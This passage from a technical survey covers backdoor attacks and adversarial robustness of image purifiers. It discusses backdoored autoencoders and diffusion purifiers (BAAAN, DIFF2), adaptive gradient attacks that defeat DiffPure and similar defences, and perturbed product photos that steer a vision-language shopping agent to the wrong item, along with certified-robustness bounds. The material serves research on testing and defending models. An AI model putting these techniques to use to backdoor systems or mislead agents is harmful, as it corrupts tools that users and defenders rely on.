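The BDMAE figure comes from Shi and colleagues, and the ZIP and BDFirewall figures come from *BDFirewall*. Both newer defences look far better, but their designers already knew about these triggers, and each new defence's figure comes from the paper that introduced that defence.

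None of the attacks in the BDMAE paper was designed to counter BDMAE. Sun and colleagues describe three of them as more challenging, but these are published attacks with small or scattered triggers. BDMAE's settings are the same throughout, so an attacker can find its limit on repainting in the paper and use a larger trigger. For triggers that cover the whole picture, Sun and colleagues suggest transforming the image before running BDMAE, and cite ZIP. The combined defence would then share ZIP's weakness to poisoning with purified pictures.

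*Beyond Small Patches* tests TRIM on a wider range of triggers, including some that earlier purifiers handle badly, but not against an attacker who knows the defence. Against the attack by Wang, Chen and colleagues, which inserts ordinary objects into the scene, TRIM cut the success rate from 91.61% to 5.13% on ten ImageNet classes, while ZIP left it at 41.20%. Clean accuracy fell from 84.17% to 78.73%. On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the success rate of a trigger split into several distant parts from 88.21% to 2.03%.

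A time-saving feature of TRIM could give attackers a way to tamper with it. TRIM stores a numerical description of every region it has checked, in one pool for harmless regions and another for triggers. When a new region is similar enough to a stored one, TRIM reuses the stored region's decision. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, only 10.23% of regions still needed repainting and a new check.

When TRIM misses a weak trigger because a stronger one is in the same picture, it stores the weak one as harmless. It might then let through later pictures that contain only the weaker trigger. The paper predicts the opposite, that storing the dominant trigger will help TRIM find the weaker one in later pictures, but it does not test the effect of the order in which triggers appear.

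Reusing the wrong decision can reduce accuracy and help attacks succeed. In a test on a subset of ImageNet, lowering the similarity needed for reuse from 0.95 to 0.80 cut clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9% and raised the attack's success rate from 6.4% to 11.8%.

### Autoencoders with a backdoor of their own

The attacks described so far put the backdoor in the classifier. An attacker who supplies the purifier can put the backdoor there instead, so the classifier need not contain one.

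Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, did this with autoencoders, although they had fraud detection in mind and not the cleaning of inputs. Their attacker trains the autoencoder and hands it over. On most batches, training is normal and the network learns to reproduce its input. On the rest, the attacker adds a coloured square to the pictures and trains the network to output a different picture:

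$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{\text{clean}}\mathcal{L}\big(x,\,R_\theta(x)\big)+\sum_{\text{triggered}}\mathcal{L}\big(x_t,\,R_\theta(G(x))\big)$$

Here *R_θ* is the autoencoder and *x_t* is the attacker's chosen output. Salem and colleagues tried two outputs, a fixed picture and the colour negative of the input.

When the intended output was a fixed picture, the mean squared error between the intended and actual outputs on triggered inputs was almost zero on all three datasets. Producing the negative of the input picture is harder, because the network has to process each picture differently depending on whether the square is there. The error for the negative was 0.0107 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0036 on CelebA, a dataset of faces. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these correspond to typical errors of about 26 and 15 grey levels.

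The backdoor raised the reconstruction error on clean pictures by less than 0.0009 in every case, so a user who checked the autoencoder on such pictures would be unlikely to notice the backdoor.

Salem and colleagues did not test the autoencoder with a classifier, so they report no attack success rate. If the fixed picture were a clear photograph of a speed-limit sign, the autoencoder would turn every stop sign with the square into that photograph. A clean classifier would then correctly label the photograph as a speed-limit sign, so the error would come entirely from the purifier.

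The paper also demonstrates backdoors in generative adversarial networks, which make pictures from random numbers. The trigger is an unusual value in the random input. This attack would be of little use against a purifier, because the defender draws the random numbers and the attacker controls only the picture.

### DIFF2: a diffusion model that protects the trigger

Diffusion models are a more attractive target because few defenders can train their own, so most users download one. Training one on a dataset of bedroom photographs took more than two weeks on eight graphics processors, according to *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduces DIFF2, an attack on diffusion models that defenders use to remove adversarial perturbations by adding noise and then denoising, as DiffPure does.

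The attacker publishes a backdoored diffusion model. The victim checks that it works as advertised and puts it in front of a classifier that the attacker has never seen and cannot change. In another version of the attack, the victim fine-tunes a clean diffusion model on a dataset in which the attacker has poisoned a small share of the images.

Li and colleagues first considered a design like that of BAAAN, in which the model turns a triggered picture into one that fools the classifier. They found that teaching the network to change some pictures while reproducing the others damaged its normal work. DIFF2 instead trains the model to reproduce both kinds faithfully and makes the trigger itself misleading to classifiers. The triggered picture is *x_r* = (1 − *α*)*x* + *αr*, the same formula as the Blended attack, where *r* is one pattern for all pictures. The full objective is

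$$\min_{r,\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_\theta(x)+a\,D_\theta(x_r)+b\,L\big(h(x_r),t\big)\Big]$$

Here *D_θ*(*x*) is the error the model with weights *θ* makes when removing noise from *x*. The first two terms make the model denoise clean and triggered pictures equally well. The last term makes the pattern push pictures towards the target class. In it, *h* is a stand-in classifier, and *L* and *t* are the classification loss and the target class, as before. The constants *a* and *b* balance the three terms.

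Li and colleagues solve the problem in two stages. They first find the pattern, using several different stand-in classifiers if possible so that it also works on the victim's classifier. They then keep the pattern unchanged while training the diffusion model on clean and triggered pictures. They train on the triggered pictures mostly at low noise levels, because defenders stop well before the end of the noising process to avoid destroying the picture.

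In this design, the pattern already fools classifiers. A clean purifier would tend to remove it, but the backdoored one restores it. The autoencoder in BAAAN, by contrast, would create the error itself.

### Why the trigger comes back

A simplified calculation shows why training on triggered pictures has this effect. Suppose the denoiser receives a noisy picture *z* and only has to decide whether the original was *x* or *x_r*. If a share *π* of its training pictures had the trigger, its best estimate is

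$$\hat x=x+w\,(x_r-x),\qquad w=\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)\,e^{-\Lambda}}$$

where *Λ* is the logarithm of how much more likely *z* is if the trigger was there. When *w* is 0 the denoiser removes the trigger, and when it is 1 the denoiser restores it in full.

For a trigger that stands out from the noise by *d* standard deviations, *Λ* averages *d*²/2. The uniform brightening described earlier, 8 grey levels over a CIFAR-10 picture, stood out by about 10 standard deviations after light noise, so *Λ* is about 50. Even if only 1% of the training pictures had the trigger, *w* would be almost 1. At the same 1%, a fainter trigger that stood out by 3 standard deviations would give a *Λ* of 4.5 and a *w* of about one half. For a model trained without the trigger, *π* is 0, so *w* is 0 however clearly the trigger shows through the noise.

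Real denoisers don't choose between two known pictures, but the calculation suggests why a small share of poisoned pictures in the fine-tuning data might be enough. It also points to a risk for defenders who train the purifier on the classifier's own data. This training makes the purifier better at restoring the right kind of picture, but if the data is poisoned, the purifier learns to treat triggered pictures as normal. It could then protect the trigger it is supposed to remove, even if no attacker targeted the purifier.

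### What DIFF2 achieved

Across the diffusion models that Li and colleagues tested, DIFF2 reduced accuracy after purification by more than 80% on images containing the trigger. It had little effect on the models' normal work, including their ability to clean ordinary adversarial examples, which the attacker also has to preserve because a victim may test for it.

DIFF2 also cut certified accuracy by more than 40%. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a given size can change its answer. One way to obtain such a proof is to add random noise to the picture many times, denoise each copy, and take the most common label. The proof remains valid under DIFF2 because it covers the denoiser and the classifier together, but for a triggered picture it may guarantee the wrong label.

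These experiments used classifiers without a backdoor, so they don't measure how well a poisoned purifier would protect the triggers in the rest of the literature. Protecting those triggers should be easier, because an attacker who supplied both networks could train the classifier to respond to any pattern. The purifier would then just have to pass that pattern through, so the attacker would need only the first two terms of the objective.

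Li and colleagues explored defences against DIFF2 and stressed how difficult it is to counter. Testing the purifier on clean images won't reveal the backdoor, because the attacker trains the model to do well on them, and inspecting the classifier won't help if the backdoor is in the purifier. Running a second purifier from an unrelated supplier might help, because that model would not have been trained to restore the trigger pattern. The pattern would then be an ordinary adversarial perturbation, so the result would depend on how well a diffusion model without the backdoor removes those.

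## Evidence from adversarial examples against diffusion purifiers

Researchers have tested diffusion purifiers against adversarial perturbations using much stronger attacks than they have used on backdoor defences. In these tests, neither the diffusion model nor the classifier has a backdoor, and the attacker usually computes each picture's perturbation by projected gradient descent (PGD). At every step, PGD moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's error, then clips the change so that no pixel differs from the original by more than a set limit, often 4 or 8 grey levels out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still labels correctly.

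### Why diffusion purification looked strong

With a perfect denoiser, the chance that DiffPure turns an input *x* into *x̂* would be proportional to

$$p(\hat x)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\bar\alpha\,\lVert \hat x-x\rVert_2^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)}\Big)$$

where *p* is the density of natural pictures and *ᾱ* falls as the purifier adds more noise. The first factor favours natural pictures and the second favours pictures close to the input. An adversarial example lies very close to a natural picture, so the output should be natural and look much like the original.

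In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD on an undefended ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 4 grey levels and fooled it on all 500 test images. When DiffPure purified the attacked images first, they fooled the classifier only 6.0% of the time. DiffPure alone caused errors on 4.8% of the unattacked images, so the attack had almost no effect, but it did not take the purifier into account.

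### Getting a gradient through the purifier

An attacker who takes the purifier into account has three main tools. Expectation over transformation, the averaging method that also inspired the hardened patch triggers, deals with randomness. The attacker purifies the picture *N* times with different noise *ξ* and averages the gradients:

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(P_{\xi_n}(x)),\,y\big)$$

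Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a way to attack purifiers whose gradient is missing or useless, such as JPEG, which rounds values. The attacker runs the real purifier on the forward pass but computes the gradient through a simpler substitute. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which treats the purifier as leaving the image unchanged, and a more elaborate one is a network trained to imitate the purifier.

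The most exact method differentiates through every denoising step. This normally takes too much memory because it requires keeping the internal results of every call to the denoiser. Checkpointing avoids this by storing only the image after each step and recomputing the internal results one step at a time during the backward pass.

Whether a purifier appears to work can depend on where the attack gets its gradients. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested neural compression models as purifiers for ImageNet images. With one of them, Hyperprior, a ResNet-50 kept 78.84% accuracy against a PGD attack that used the purifier's true gradients, as high as with no attack. Accuracy fell to 0.98% when the attack took its gradients from an imitation network instead. Random numbers worked no worse than the true gradients, which means the true gradients gave the attack no useful information,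 a problem known as gradient masking.

Repeated JPEG compression also falsely appeared robust. When Räber and colleagues compressed each picture 50 times, accuracy was 67.92% against an attacker who differentiated through all 50 rounds, but 7.10% against one who differentiated through a single round.

DiffPure's reported robustness was also revised downward. Its original evaluation computed gradients with an approximation called the adjoint method. A 2023 re-evaluation differentiated directly through a copy of the denoising process with steps five times as long, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from about 74% to 47%. The same work proposed a stronger purifier, but Räber and colleagues point out that it was tested only with the attack that had broken DiffPure.

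### Why the identity shortcut fails on diffusion models

The identity approximation works reasonably well for JPEG and blur but badly for diffusion. Wang and colleagues compared it with a real gradient through a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps. In both cases they optimised the perturbation on this short purifier, averaging over noise, then tested it unchanged on other purifiers. The table shows how often the ResNet-50 gave a wrong label.

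| Purifier in front of the classifier | Identity gradient | Gradient through three denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and blur | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 63.6% |

The explanation comes from maps of what each purifier does to a clean picture. Blur and JPEG change it little, so the identity function reasonably approximates them. A diffusion purifier redraws structure even when there is nothing to remove, so the classifier's gradient at the purified picture no longer shows how to change the input. The maps are only an illustration, but the success rates are consistent with them.

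Räber and colleagues spent about 2,000 GPU-hours training a network to imitate a diffusion purifier, then used it to build an attack. The attack did not lower accuracy on 100 pictures, which was 69.0% with the attack and 68.0% without it. They suspect that the network couldn't capture how much the purifier's output varies from one run to the next.

Wang and colleagues also show that an attacker doesn't need the victim's purifier. Perturbations optimised through their three-step stand-in model still got past DiffPure. The choice of stand-in matters, however, since perturbations optimised through a simple averaging filter had a success rate of 7.4% against DiffPure.

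### Exact gradients

The 2023 re-evaluation still used a shortened copy of the purification process. In 2025, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu's *DiffBreak* identified errors in attacks that were said to differentiate through the complete process. In some, rounding made the backward pass call the denoiser at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. Others averaged over too few noise draws, so their gradients were unreliable. After fixing these faults, they attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes limited to 8 grey levels. When each final image was purified once, robust accuracy was 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation by other researchers.

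They also offer a theorem to explain why purification fails. They describe the attack as changing the denoiser's parameters, but only figuratively, since the weights stay fixed. The formula above assumes a perfect denoiser, but a real one is a neural network that makes mistakes on unusual inputs. An attacker who uses gradients through every step can find inputs on which those mistakes add up.

MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, shows that a missing gradient term can make a defense look much more robust than it is. It generates the picture from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the generation. The steering is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it again, which standard software doesn't do by default. The designers reported robust accuracies above 92% on CIFAR-10. When the attack included the missing term, a majority vote over 128 purified copies gave the right label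 for 25.78% or 27.73% of attacked pictures, depending on the classifier.

### One purification is too few

Because the purifier is random, a single test can badly understate the chance of success for an attacker who can resubmit an image. A perturbation that fools the classifier on 30% of purifications will usually fail one test, but it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

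Kassis and colleagues therefore used two stricter measures. Worst-case accuracy counts a picture as misclassified if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label. Majority accuracy takes a majority vote over the ten purified copies. In the example, at least six of the ten copies would have to be wrong, which happens about 5% of the time. A perturbation that works on 70% of purifications would win the vote about 85% of the time, so voting helps against unreliable perturbations but makes reliable ones succeed more often.

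The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that also steers its output towards the input.

| Purifier | Gradient used by the attacker | Worst-case accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | None (clean pictures) | 89.06% | 91.02% |
| DiffPure | Identity | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | None (clean pictures) | 91.80% | 92.19% |
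| GDMP | Identity | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Exact | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The worst-case figures are a harsh measure because Kassis and colleagues repeat the ten purifications at every step of an attack of up to 100 steps, which leaves a lot of room for a chance error. Chance matters much less for the majority accuracies, but they are also poor.

### A coarse perturbation that defeats the vote

The robustness that remained under voting came from the purifier's noise, which hides sharp changes to individual pixels. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together. It passes the picture through a chain of smoothing filters, with a separate set of weights for every pixel, and optimises those weights along with a direct change to the picture. The attack limits perceptual difference, measured by LPIPS, instead of the change to each pixel.

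With exact gradients, this attack left majority-vote accuracy between 0% and 3.13% across both purifiers, two CIFAR-10 classifiers and three ImageNet classifiers. Each test used 256 images, so the defender classified at most eight correctly. The defender took the vote over 128 copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Some pixels may change by more than 8 grey levels under this limit, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the table. The attack needs these larger changes, but a backdoor attacker can usually make them too.

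A coarse change gets through the noise for the same reason as the uniform brightening and the smooth stripes discussed earlier.

### Realistic compression and the price of an attack

Räber and colleagues asked whether a purifier is harder to attack when its outputs look realistic. At its high-realism setting, one of their compression models, CRDR, generates plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, to replace detail lost in compression. The table shows ResNet-50 accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images, with adversarial perturbations limited to 4 grey levels.

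| Setting | No attack | 10 PGD steps | 400 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.14% | 16.24% | 7.68% |
| High realism | 62.02% | 36.10% | 19.22% |

Greater realism improves the defence, though part of the gain comes from better accuracy on clean images. After 400 attack steps, the classifier kept 31% of its original accuracy at the high-realism setting and 17% at the low one. Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking can't explain the difference, because the classifier's error changes about equally smoothly with the input at both settings. However, 400 steps did far more damage than 10, and an accuracy of 19.22% is not a strong defence. Adding the purifier to 11 adversarially trained classifiers made every one less accurate, with or without an attack.

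They left out diffusion-based compression because attacking it took too much computation. In a small test, they attacked the diffusion purifier from the 2023 re-evaluation on 64 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, with a perturbation limit of 8 grey levels. This took two days on two A100 GPUs, or 16 pictures per GPU per day. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 of 100 steps, and only 14.1% of the pictures were classified correctly at every step.

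At that rate, one image takes 90 minutes, compared with the 2.3 minutes that Wang and colleagues needed with their three-step stand-in. The time needed to compute exact gradients is therefore a poor guide to the time needed for a successful attack.

### Web agents that shop

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) moved the test from classifiers to an AI agent. The agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at a rendered shop page with five products and picks the one it was told to find. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. Pixels may change by up to 64 grey levels, so the perturbation is visible, but people could still recognise the products.

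The main purifier was a four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise to the region the model attends to than to the rest. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 attacked pages, first when the attacker did not know the defence and then when the attacker optimised through it.

| Defence | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
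| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise, no denoising | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, stronger background noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

These results are much more favorable to diffusion than those of Kassis and colleagues, but Lin and colleagues call them upper bounds. On 20 of the pages, tripling the attack steps and adding a restart cut accuracy behind the fixed-noise purifier by another 15 points. To check for gradient masking, they also raised the perturbation limit to 128 grey levels. Accuracy fell to 30% and 35% for the two purifiers they checked, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the gradients did carry information.

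An attacker can prepare for a defence without knowing exactly what it is. Lin and colleagues tested this on photographs containing text, with perturbations limited to 8 grey levels. They hardened one perturbation against JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. A defender using quality 20, outside that range, kept 70.6% accuracy. Adding a perturbation hardened on qualities from 10 to 95 reduced this to 58.5%. Patch triggers trained under a limited range of shrinkage behaved the same way.

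Lin and colleagues also tested a purifier that estimates from each input how much noise to add. It treated coarse perturbations as ordinary content and barely raised its estimate for them. A fixed noise level with the same loss of clean accuracy did 18.3 points better. Backdoor purifiers such as SampDetox may have the same weakness, because they also use the input to decide where to add strong noise.

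### Perturbations that make the denoiser fail

Some people optimise perturbations against a denoiser to protect their own pictures. Anyone with a few photographs of a person can fine-tune an image generator to produce fakes, so researchers have designed protective perturbations that spoil this fine-tuning. The forger can respond by purifying the photographs first. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces AntiPure, a perturbation designed to resist this purification.

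Diffusion purifiers are difficult to attack. Earlier protective perturbations exploited Stable Diffusion's fragile encoder, but purifiers that work directly on pixels don't have one. Their weights are also frozen, so poisoned images can't corrupt them, and they add too little noise for an attacker to change an image's overall structure. AntiPure therefore targets fine detail. Its objective is to raise the denoiser's error, strengthen the finest patterns in each small block of the output, and push the denoiser to make the same prediction at different noise levels.

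Yang and colleagues purified protected photographs of celebrities, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them and measured how closely the generated faces resembled the real person. A lower score means better protection, and unprotected photographs scored 0.69. With an earlier perturbation, Anti-DB, the score rose from 0.602 after 10 rounds of purification to 0.639 after 40, as the purifier removed the protection. With AntiPure, it fell from 0.636 to 0.599 over the same rounds, because the denoiser could make further errors in each round.

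The effect is modest and requires access to the purifier's weights, but it qualifies the rule that only coarse patterns survive. A fine pattern can also affect the purified image if it makes the purifier produce fine errors.

### The two attackers compared

The adversarial-example attacker solves a new problem for each picture, with the classifier *f* fixed:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\,L\big(f(P_\xi(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

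Here *δ* is the perturbation and *ε* its limit. A backdoor attacker usually keeps the trigger fixed and lets training change the classifier instead.

| | Adversarial-example attacker | Backdoor attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Honest | Shaped by the attacker's data or training |
| Change to the picture | Computed for each picture | Usually chosen before training |
| Work at test time | Minutes of computing or more | Adding the trigger |
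| Aim in most tests | Any wrong label | One chosen label |
| What has to get through the purifier | A change that already misleads the classifier | Any trace the classifier can learn |

The same lessons about testing apply to backdoor triggers. If every picture with the BadNets patch had the average 5.53% chance of getting past ZIP each time it was purified, an attacker who submitted the same picture ten times would get it through at least once 43% of the time. A defender therefore needs to purify each test picture repeatedly.

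Voting across purified copies would help against that patch, but it could make an attack trained on purified pictures more successful. If that attack's 79.89% success rate against ZIP applied equally to every picture, at least six of ten purified copies would be classified as the target class 97% of the time.

Keeping the purifier secret is also weak protection against either attacker, because a backdoor attacker could test triggers on the same kind of stand-in.

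The near-zero accuracies do not carry over to ordinary triggers, because Kassis and colleagues' attacker needs gradients for every picture, and someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot compute anything for each photograph. The attack still sets a minimum level of risk, since an attacker who can run it does not need a backdoor.

High robust accuracy against adversarial examples doesn't show that a purifier will stop backdoor triggers. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, a median of 91% of the energy of their coarse perturbations remained in the product photo after the four-step purifier, yet the agent usually chose correctly. The agent's model had no backdoor, and the remaining perturbation had little effect on it. A backdoored model could have learned to treat that remaining perturbation as its trigger.

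## Can a known purifier be robust?

A known purifier is robust only if it leaves too little of a trigger for any classifier to respond to. That depends on how much purified triggered images still differ from purified clean ones.

### The argument against

The case against known purifiers has four premises:

- The attacker supplies the classifier and can make it compute any function.
- The attacker knows the purifier, though not the random numbers it will draw at test time.
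- The trigger can be any change to a picture.
- The purifier keeps what distinguishes one class from another, because it would be useless otherwise.

Let *Q*₀ be the distribution of purified clean pictures from classes other than *t*, and *Q*₁ the distribution of the same pictures when the attacker adds the trigger before purification. The backdoored classifier returns *t* for some set *A* of purified pictures. ASR is then *Q*₁(*A*). The false-activation rate (FAR), the share of clean pictures from other classes that the classifier assigns to *t*, is *Q*₀(*A*). Their difference has a ceiling:

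$$\text{ASR}-\text{FAR}=Q_1(A)-Q_0(A)\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(Q_0,Q_1)=\sup_B\,\lvert Q_1(B)-Q_0(B)\rvert$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Suppose a purifier leaves a mark of varying strength, with these hypothetical frequencies:

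| Mark left after purification | Clean pictures | Triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% |
| Faint | 20% | 20% |
| Clear | 8% | 30% |
| Strong | 2% | 40% |

A classifier that returns *t* for either clear or strong marks has an ASR of 70% and a false-activation rate of 10%. The 60-point difference equals the total variation distance, so no classifier can achieve a larger one. An attacker more worried about discovery could have the classifier return *t* only for strong marks, which lowers the ASR to 40% and the false-activation rate to 2%.

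An attacker who has the purifier doesn't need to know the two distributions exactly, because they can produce any number of pictures of both kinds and train a network to tell them apart. They then put that network inside the classifier, which returns *t* when the network detects a triggered picture and the normal label otherwise.

The last two premises guarantee that some trigger has a distance close to 1. If a classifier without a backdoor, given purified images, recognises 90% of speed-limit signs and mistakes 1% of other signs for them, the distance between the two groups after purification is at least 0.89. An attacker who covers a stop sign with a speed-limit sign will therefore get past any useful purifier.

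That attack needs no backdoor, and a purifier should not undo it. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is almost trivial when the trigger has no limits. A purifier can be robust only to triggers of a limited size or kind.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise fails for a poison-only attacker, who can't write a detector into the classifier and has to hope that training produces one. ZIP shows that training can be enough. With ZIP in place, the random overlay in Shi and colleagues' enhanced attack succeeded on 75.21% of triggered pictures, and clean accuracy was 75.79%. Even if every misclassified clean picture went to the target class, the false-activation rate would be only 27%, so the distance between purified clean and purified triggered pictures must be at least 0.48 for that overlay.

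Defenders can also make the first premise false by training a classifier on data they trust or by changing how the supplied classifier works. Otherwise, they have to assume that the classifier will use whatever the purifier leaves.

The second premise is usually realistic, since many purifiers rely on public networks and an imitation often works almost as well. A defender can gain most by changing the third premise, because limiting the trigger makes it possible to calculate how much a purifier lets through.

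### Noise before anything else

Suppose a purifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the denoiser and classifier then work only from the noisy copy. DiffPure has this design.

Let *r* be the norm of the trigger, the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the pixel values. The best way to detect a known trigger in a noisy copy of a known picture is to add up the evidence along the trigger's own pattern. The problem then reduces to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are *r*/*σ* standard deviations apart, and the distance between them is

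$$\mathrm{TV}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, use this formula as one component of a larger certificate.

The formula extends to a whole purifier because nothing the denoiser or classifier does to the noisy copy can increase the distance. The limit therefore holds even if the classifier comes from a hostile supplier or the denoiser is backdoored, provided the defender adds the noise. Averaging over many pictures can't increase the distance either, so the limit also applies to *Q*₀ and *Q*₁.

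By the same reasoning, ASR is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(FAR) + *r*/*σ*) for a given false-activation rate (FAR). The table shows both limits for CIFAR-10 images with *σ* = 0.5.

| Trigger | Norm *r* | Largest possible distance | Largest possible ASR if FAR is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of norm 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 3% |
| Any change of norm 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 37% |
| Whole picture brighter by 8 grey levels | 1.74 | 0.92 | 88% |
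| 3×3 patch, from black to white | 5.20 | nearly 1 | nearly 100% |

The patch changes 27 values by 1 each, so its L2 norm is √27, or about 5.2, which is large even though the patch looks small. Keeping the distance below 0.5 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 3.9, nearly four times the range from black to white, which would hide the picture completely.

Even *σ* = 0.5 is heavy noise, corresponding to *ᾱ* = 0.5 in the diffusion formula. At *ᾱ* = 0.9, *σ* is about 0.17, and a trigger of norm 1 can reach a distance of 0.997. Larger pictures are also harder to protect. Brightening a whole 224×224 picture by one grey level is a change of norm 1.52, which allows a distance of 0.87 at *σ* = 0.5.

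These figures are upper limits, and a real trigger may fall well short of them. The formula assumes that the detector has the original picture. Ordinary photographs vary in brightness, so a classifier without the original can't reliably tell whether an attacker slightly brightened a picture. Triggers that don't occur in ordinary pictures come closer to the limits.

### When the input takes a second route

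The limit doesn't apply to ZIP, even though ZIP generates detail from pure noise. At each step, ZIP copies in the coarse layer of the original input, which includes the trigger's remainder *A*†*Ap* and never passes through the noise. With full guidance, a classifier could recover that layer exactly from the purified picture, so the distance for a single picture would be 1 whenever the remainder isn't zero.

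Other purifiers also have a second route from input to output. BDMAE copies at least three quarters of the picture unchanged, and SemPurify extracts its tags and embedding before it blurs the input. A defender could restore the limit by adding noise first and running the whole purifier on the noisy copy, but the guidance would then be noisy too, and the restored picture would be less faithful.

Randomly hiding parts of the picture can give a limit that suits patch triggers better. Suppose a purifier keeps 49 of 196 image patches, chosen at random, and repaints the rest using only those. A trigger inside one image patch is kept only a quarter of the time, so its distance is at most 0.25, however bright it is. If the trigger spans four image patches, the limit rises to 0.69, and for an overlay on the whole picture there is no useful limit. BDMAE's random masks are the same size, but BDMAE uses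 them only to find the trigger and then starts again from the original picture.

### What a certificate promises

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies already described, turns the limit into a guarantee. Suppose the classifier gives the right label on 99% of the noisy copies of a clean picture, with *σ* = 0.5. If an attacker adds any trigger of norm 1, the classifier still gives the right label on at least 63% of the noisy copies, so that label wins the vote. If the classifier is right on only 90% of the clean picture's noisy copies, the guaranteed share falls to 24%, and the trigger could change the result.

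The guarantee rules out a change in the label, but a stable label can still be wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that a malicious supplier can choose an input and corrupt the classifier's answers for all inputs near it. All the noisy copies then fall in the corrupted region, and the vote returns the attacker's label. Overall accuracy hardly changes, because the region contains almost no ordinary inputs.

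Unlike a reusable trigger, this attack needs a separate corrupted region, prepared in advance, for each picture. A supplier could use it to get one particular driver's number plate misread. A trigger that works on any picture has to leave the clean versions alone, and the noise limits its ability to do so.

The guarantee is less reassuring when the defender sees only the triggered picture, as is usually the case. A confident vote for *t* means that every picture within the certified distance would also be labeled *t*, including the clean original if the trigger is small enough. So either no small trigger caused the label, or the classifier mislabels the clean picture too.

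### Certificates that cover the training data

Researchers have also built certificates for a defender who trains on data that an attacker may have poisoned. These guarantee that the attacker's changes to the training set and the test picture did not alter the prediction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calls a procedure (*R*, *ρ*)-robust if its prediction stays the same whenever the training set changes by at most *R* and the test picture by at most *ρ*.

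*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) made the first attempt to certify robustness against backdoors. It treats training and prediction as one function and adds noise to both the training data and the test picture. Tests on a subset of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, showed that this kind of certificate was possible in principle but had limited effectiveness. *RAB* (2020) extended the method to give guarantees for several kinds of model and noise.

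Changes to many training pictures add up. If an attacker alters 100 pictures by a norm of 1 each, the whole dataset changes by a norm of √100, or 10. The noise has to mask the whole change at once, and noise strong enough to do that would leave little for a network to learn from.

Rose and Oprea get round this by training each of many networks on a small random sample, or bag, of the data and taking a vote. Most bags contain few poisoned pictures. If each network draws *k* pictures from a training set of *n*, of which the attacker altered *m*, the total variation distance is at most

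$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\mathrm{Binom}\Big(s;k,\frac mn\Big)\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_f^2\,s+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

Here *s* is the number of poisoned pictures in the bag, and *ε*_f and *ε*_te are the largest norms of the change to a training picture and to the test picture.

Suppose the attacker alters 100 of 20,000 pictures, each network trains on 100, both norms are 1, and *σ* is 0.5. About 61% of bags then contain no poisoned picture, and *τ* is 0.75. Adding the same noise to the whole training set without sampling would give a limit of almost 1. The trigger on the test picture alone accounts for 0.68, so the poisoning adds little in this example, and stronger protection would mainly require more noise at test time.

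Rose and Oprea compute their actual certificates with finer measures than total variation distance. They compared their method with RAB on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with both norms limited to 1. RAB certified nothing useful once the attacker had poisoned more than 0.5% of the training set, while their method still certified over 45% of test images with 2% poisoned.

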